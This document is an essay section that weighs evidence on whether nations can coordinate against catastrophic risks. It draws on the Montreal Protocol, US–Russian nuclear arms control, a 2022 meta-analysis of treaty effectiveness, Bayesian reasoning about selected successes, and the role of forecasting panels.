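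Countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because some of these gases stay in the air for around a century. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments keep their current policies.

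#### The world without the treaty

In 2009, NASA scientists led by Paul Newman published a simulation of a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and production grew by 3% a year. By 2020, 17% of the ozone that existed in 1980 had disappeared in the simulation, and by 2065 two thirds had. This gives an unusually clear picture of what would have happened without regulation, because chemists understand how these gases destroy ozone.

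But the simulation cannot show what governments would have done without the treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and it is hard to believe that governments would have let production grow for decades as skin cancer became steadily more common. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each country pursuing its own interest. The treaty therefore accounts for only part of the difference between the real world and the simulated one. It probably made the most difference in the poorer countries that needed payments to join.

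#### Why it was easier than most

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell substitutes, and a worldwide rule would stop competitors from undercutting it with cheap CFCs. Countries gave up fairly little by complying with the Montreal Protocol once substitutes were available, and those that stayed out faced its trade restrictions.

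Some producers still profited from cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. Outsiders could therefore detect cheating by measuring the air, and after they exposed it, the Chinese government tightened enforcement and emissions soon fell again.

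The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence that nearly all governments can coordinate when a few firms dominate production, substitutes exist and the damage from cheating builds up gradually. It is much weaker evidence that they can coordinate against dangers where a single violation could be catastrophic. The years of extra CFC-11 emissions delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but an illicit factory that made a pathogen able to kill everyone might do its damage before anybody noticed.

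### Nuclear arms control

Nuclear weapons come closer to that kind of danger. The global number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen to roughly 12,000 by 2026. Nearly all of the reduction was in the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals.

#### What the treaties contributed

Arms control was only one reason nuclear stockpiles shrank. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, five years before the country's first agreement with the Soviet Union to limit strategic weapons, partly because military planners no longer wanted so many small warheads. The world total fell fastest after the Cold War ended, when both governments had less reason to keep large arsenals and Russia could hardly afford one.

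The United States and the Soviet Union made their restraint depend on each other's. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. In the autumn of 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and President Gorbachev responded with similar cuts within days. The two governments had no treaty for these weapons and no agreed way to verify the withdrawals, so they relied on example and trust.

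The strategic arms treaties limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, but did not require either side to dismantle the warheads it removed. Each side chose to dismantle thousands anyway, so it is difficult to say how many warheads would exist today without the treaties.

#### What public movements contributed

In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race, and huge crowds marched in European capitals the following year. The New York marchers did not get the freeze they asked for, but the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that such movements pushed leaders towards restraint throughout the Cold War. Others give more weight to Gorbachev's convictions and the state of the Soviet economy. These explanations are compatible, since Gorbachev and his advisers were in contact with Western peace activists and scientists. Nobody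 has found a way to measure how much the movement contributed.

#### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, allowed the United States and Russia each 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep respecting them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. When it expired in February 2026, President Trump called for a new treaty instead, and the two arsenals had no binding limit for the first time in decades.

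The United States and Russia keep stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, so the number deployed could rise much faster than it fell. China, which was never part of their arms control treaties, had built up to around 600 warheads by 2025. The world total is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, but the number available for military use has begun to grow.

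The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had already ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials believed they had detected a violation, but beyond protests and sanctions their main remedy was to withdraw, which removed the limits on both sides. Unlike in the CFC-11 case, detection did not bring the accused party back into compliance.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear arms control |
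|---|---|---|
| Same structure as the gravest dangers | Partly: few producers, but one violation does little harm | More closely: few rivals, each able to cause a catastrophe |
| Effect compared with the alternative | Yes, though the simulated alternative is pessimistic | No reliable comparison |
| Compliance checked | Yes, from air samples | Yes for deployed strategic weapons, until 2020 |
| Held when breaking it paid | Mostly | For some decades, but the main treaties have lapsed |
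| Stand-in for the risk fell | Yes: ozone-depleting gases | Yes: warheads, though not necessarily the chance of war |

Rivals who deeply distrust each other can coordinate for decades, longer than many sceptics would expect, but they have not shown that they can do so for a century. The fall in nuclear warheads from 70,000 to 12,000 is a poor measure of the fall in extinction risk. If 12,000 warheads could still cause the same collapse of harvests, the cuts made a war less destructive in many places but did little to lower the chance that it would kill everyone.

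### How treaties have done in general

People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked. The fairest way to correct for this selection bias is to look at many treaties, as Hoffman, Baral and colleagues did in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effect. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, described the work in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

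The study covered 53 treaties, although Earth.Org calls it an analysis of 250,000 agreements. Roughly 250,000 international treaties exist, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, so the study covered about one in 5,000.

#### What the researchers found

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties may have done harm. In the studies, countries that joined the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

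Outside trade and finance, the only design feature the researchers found that might make a treaty more effective was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. This is consistent with the results of the game in which players made generous pledges under public scrutiny and then broke them.

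Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to have larger effects. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five, whose members may be more alike to begin with and feel more accountable to one another. If the pattern is real, it is mildly encouraging for nuclear weapons and advanced AI, where a few parties make most of the important decisions.

The effects were also larger when researchers evaluated a treaty around the time countries signed it than when they evaluated it after ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between governments, may change behaviour more than the law does later. A more worrying explanation is that the effect wears off. An agreement meant to reduce extinction risk for a century has to keep working long after the publicity ends.

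#### How much weight the results can bear

Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may lack rigorous studies, and they call for better evidence. The researchers had at least set out their methods in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to get a striking result.

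The meta-analysis of treaty studies combined research on subjects as different as child labour and fishing by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. A small effect in a very large study can have the same Z-statistic as a large effect in a small study. The average for a policy area therefore indicates how consistently studies detected effects, but is a poor guide to how much good the treaties did.

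Another difficulty is that countries choose which treaties to join. A treaty that attracts the most willing countries will seem to have caused behaviour they had already planned, while one that repressive governments join for show will seem less effective than it is. Political scientists were arguing about this well before Hoffman's study. Jana von Stein had criticised earlier research on countries that accepted a rule of the International Monetary Fund, because those countries differed from the rest to begin with. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both attract countries already inclined to comply and constrain them after they join. They accepted that the bias is a real problem but denied that it explained away the treaty's effect. The finding about enforcement has the same weakness, since governments that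 accept sanctions may have been more committed from the start.

The analysis is also least informative about the treaties that matter most here. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes New START and the other agreements between Washington and Moscow. It cannot compare members with non-members once every country has joined, as with the Montreal Protocol. If a treaty lowers a global risk, it also protects non-members, so the comparison would miss its main benefit.

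The results still justify some pessimism. A treaty on dangerous research negotiated among nearly 200 countries, with annual reports and no penalties, would be the type that performed worst. Treaties among a few capable states, with penalties and trade restrictions, have a better record.

### How far one success should move a sceptic

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that coordination against some danger is feasible. She then learns of a past success that was twice as likely to happen if such coordination is feasible as if it is not. Her odds were 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 2 to 4, or a probability of 33%. In general, if the evidence is L times as likely when coordination is feasible, a starting probability p becomes

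pL / (pL + 1 − p).

| How many times as likely the evidence is if coordination is feasible | Her confidence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (a relevant failure) | 11% |
| 1.01 (a century of survival, in the example above) | 20.2% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 71% |

L depends on which effort the Montreal Protocol is being used as evidence for. For a ban on another industrial chemical with affordable substitutes, L might be 5 or more. For a pause in the most profitable AI research, it might be 1.2, which would raise her confidence only to 23%. These numbers are judgements, but writing them down makes it easier to see what two people disagree about.

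Two successes that each double the odds would raise her estimate that coordination is feasible to 50% if they were independent. The Montreal Protocol and the 1987 missile treaty were not fully independent, since both came out of the same few years of unusually good relations between the superpowers, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

How she came across the success matters even more. Imagine 20 comparable past efforts, each with a 40% chance of success if coordination of this kind is feasible and a 20% chance if it isn't. If she picks one at random and it succeeded, her confidence rises from 20% to 33%. But if an enthusiast searches all 20 and shows her one that succeeded, her confidence rises only to 20.2%. The chance of at least one success among the 20 is more than 99.9% if such coordination is feasible, but it is still about 98.8% if it isn't.

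She would learn far more from the whole list. If 8 of the 20 efforts succeeded, her confidence should rise to 67%, and if only 4 did, it should fall to 4%. So Hoffman's study, despite its faults, deserves at least as much attention as the history of the ozone layer. No one has compiled an equally systematic list of efforts to restrain dangerous technology. Doing so, with the failures included, would be among the most useful things a researcher could do on this question.

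### What panels of forecasters can add

Expert panels have not been able to agree on the risk of extinction, and nobody can check their estimates in time to learn from them. They can do better at forecasting the steps toward coordination. A panel could estimate the chance that five particular governments will sign an agreement within three years, or that inspectors will gain access to a certain type of laboratory. Those estimates could be checked against what happened within a few years.

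Feasibility is the probability of success if an agent tries, so a panel can estimate it directly. The panel could estimate how likely a verified ban on some weapon is by 2035, and how likely it is if the American and Chinese leaders both propose one by 2028. If the answers are 3% and 50%, the main obstacle is getting the leaders to propose it. If the second answer is only 4%, a campaign to win over the leaders probably targets the wrong obstacle.

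Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as estimates of what a proposal or treaty would cause. Suppose forecasters give a ban a 50% chance of being agreed if leaders propose it. Leaders are more likely to propose a ban when relations are already good or just after a frightening accident, so the 50% may reflect those circumstances more than the effect of the proposal. A campaigner who secures the same proposal in worse times should expect a lower chance. Similarly, if a panel puts extinction risk at 4% with a treaty in force and 5% without one, the treaty may not account for the whole difference, because a world that can agree on a treaty may be safer for other reasons. Forecasters can partly correct for this if the organisers ask them to hold the state of international relations fixed.

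A panel's accuracy on three-year forecasts is limited evidence of its accuracy on century-long ones. Scoring the three-year forecasts would at least identify forecasters who are consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about cooperation.

### What would count against feasibility

If no finding could lower someone's confidence that coordination is feasible, her confidence does not rest on evidence. Several findings should lower it:

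- Laboratories resume work on a dangerous organism within a few years of promising to stop, even though the promise cost them little.
- Outsiders regularly take over most of the dangerous work that members of an agreement give up.
- Treaties with penalties turn out to do no better than treaties without them, once researchers compare countries that were equally willing at the start.
- The United States and Russia rapidly enlarge their deployed arsenals after New START, although both governments say they would prefer limits.
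- Groups of states or companies detect violations, have the means to respond, and repeatedly choose not to.
- Panels with a good record on short-range questions give proposed agreements little chance even if the leading governments back them.

A lack of past success is weaker evidence that coordination is infeasible when nobody has seriously tried it. Lawford-Smith points out that someone a few hundred years ago might have asked whether abolishing slavery was feasible. The record up to then would have looked discouraging, but abolition was feasible.

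Even a real failure to coordinate doesn't always show that coordination is infeasible. In Lawford-Smith's main example, four furniture removers have dropped a piano on a child, and only all four together can lift it. If each has good reason to think that another will run away, none of them is obliged to take his corner, and the child dies although the four were strong enough to save her. A treaty can fail for the same reason if the governments are in an assurance game, and an organiser who makes them more confident in one another may later succeed. A treaty that collapses although every member trusted the others to comply is much stronger evidence against feasibility, because it suggests that at least one member preferred to be without it.
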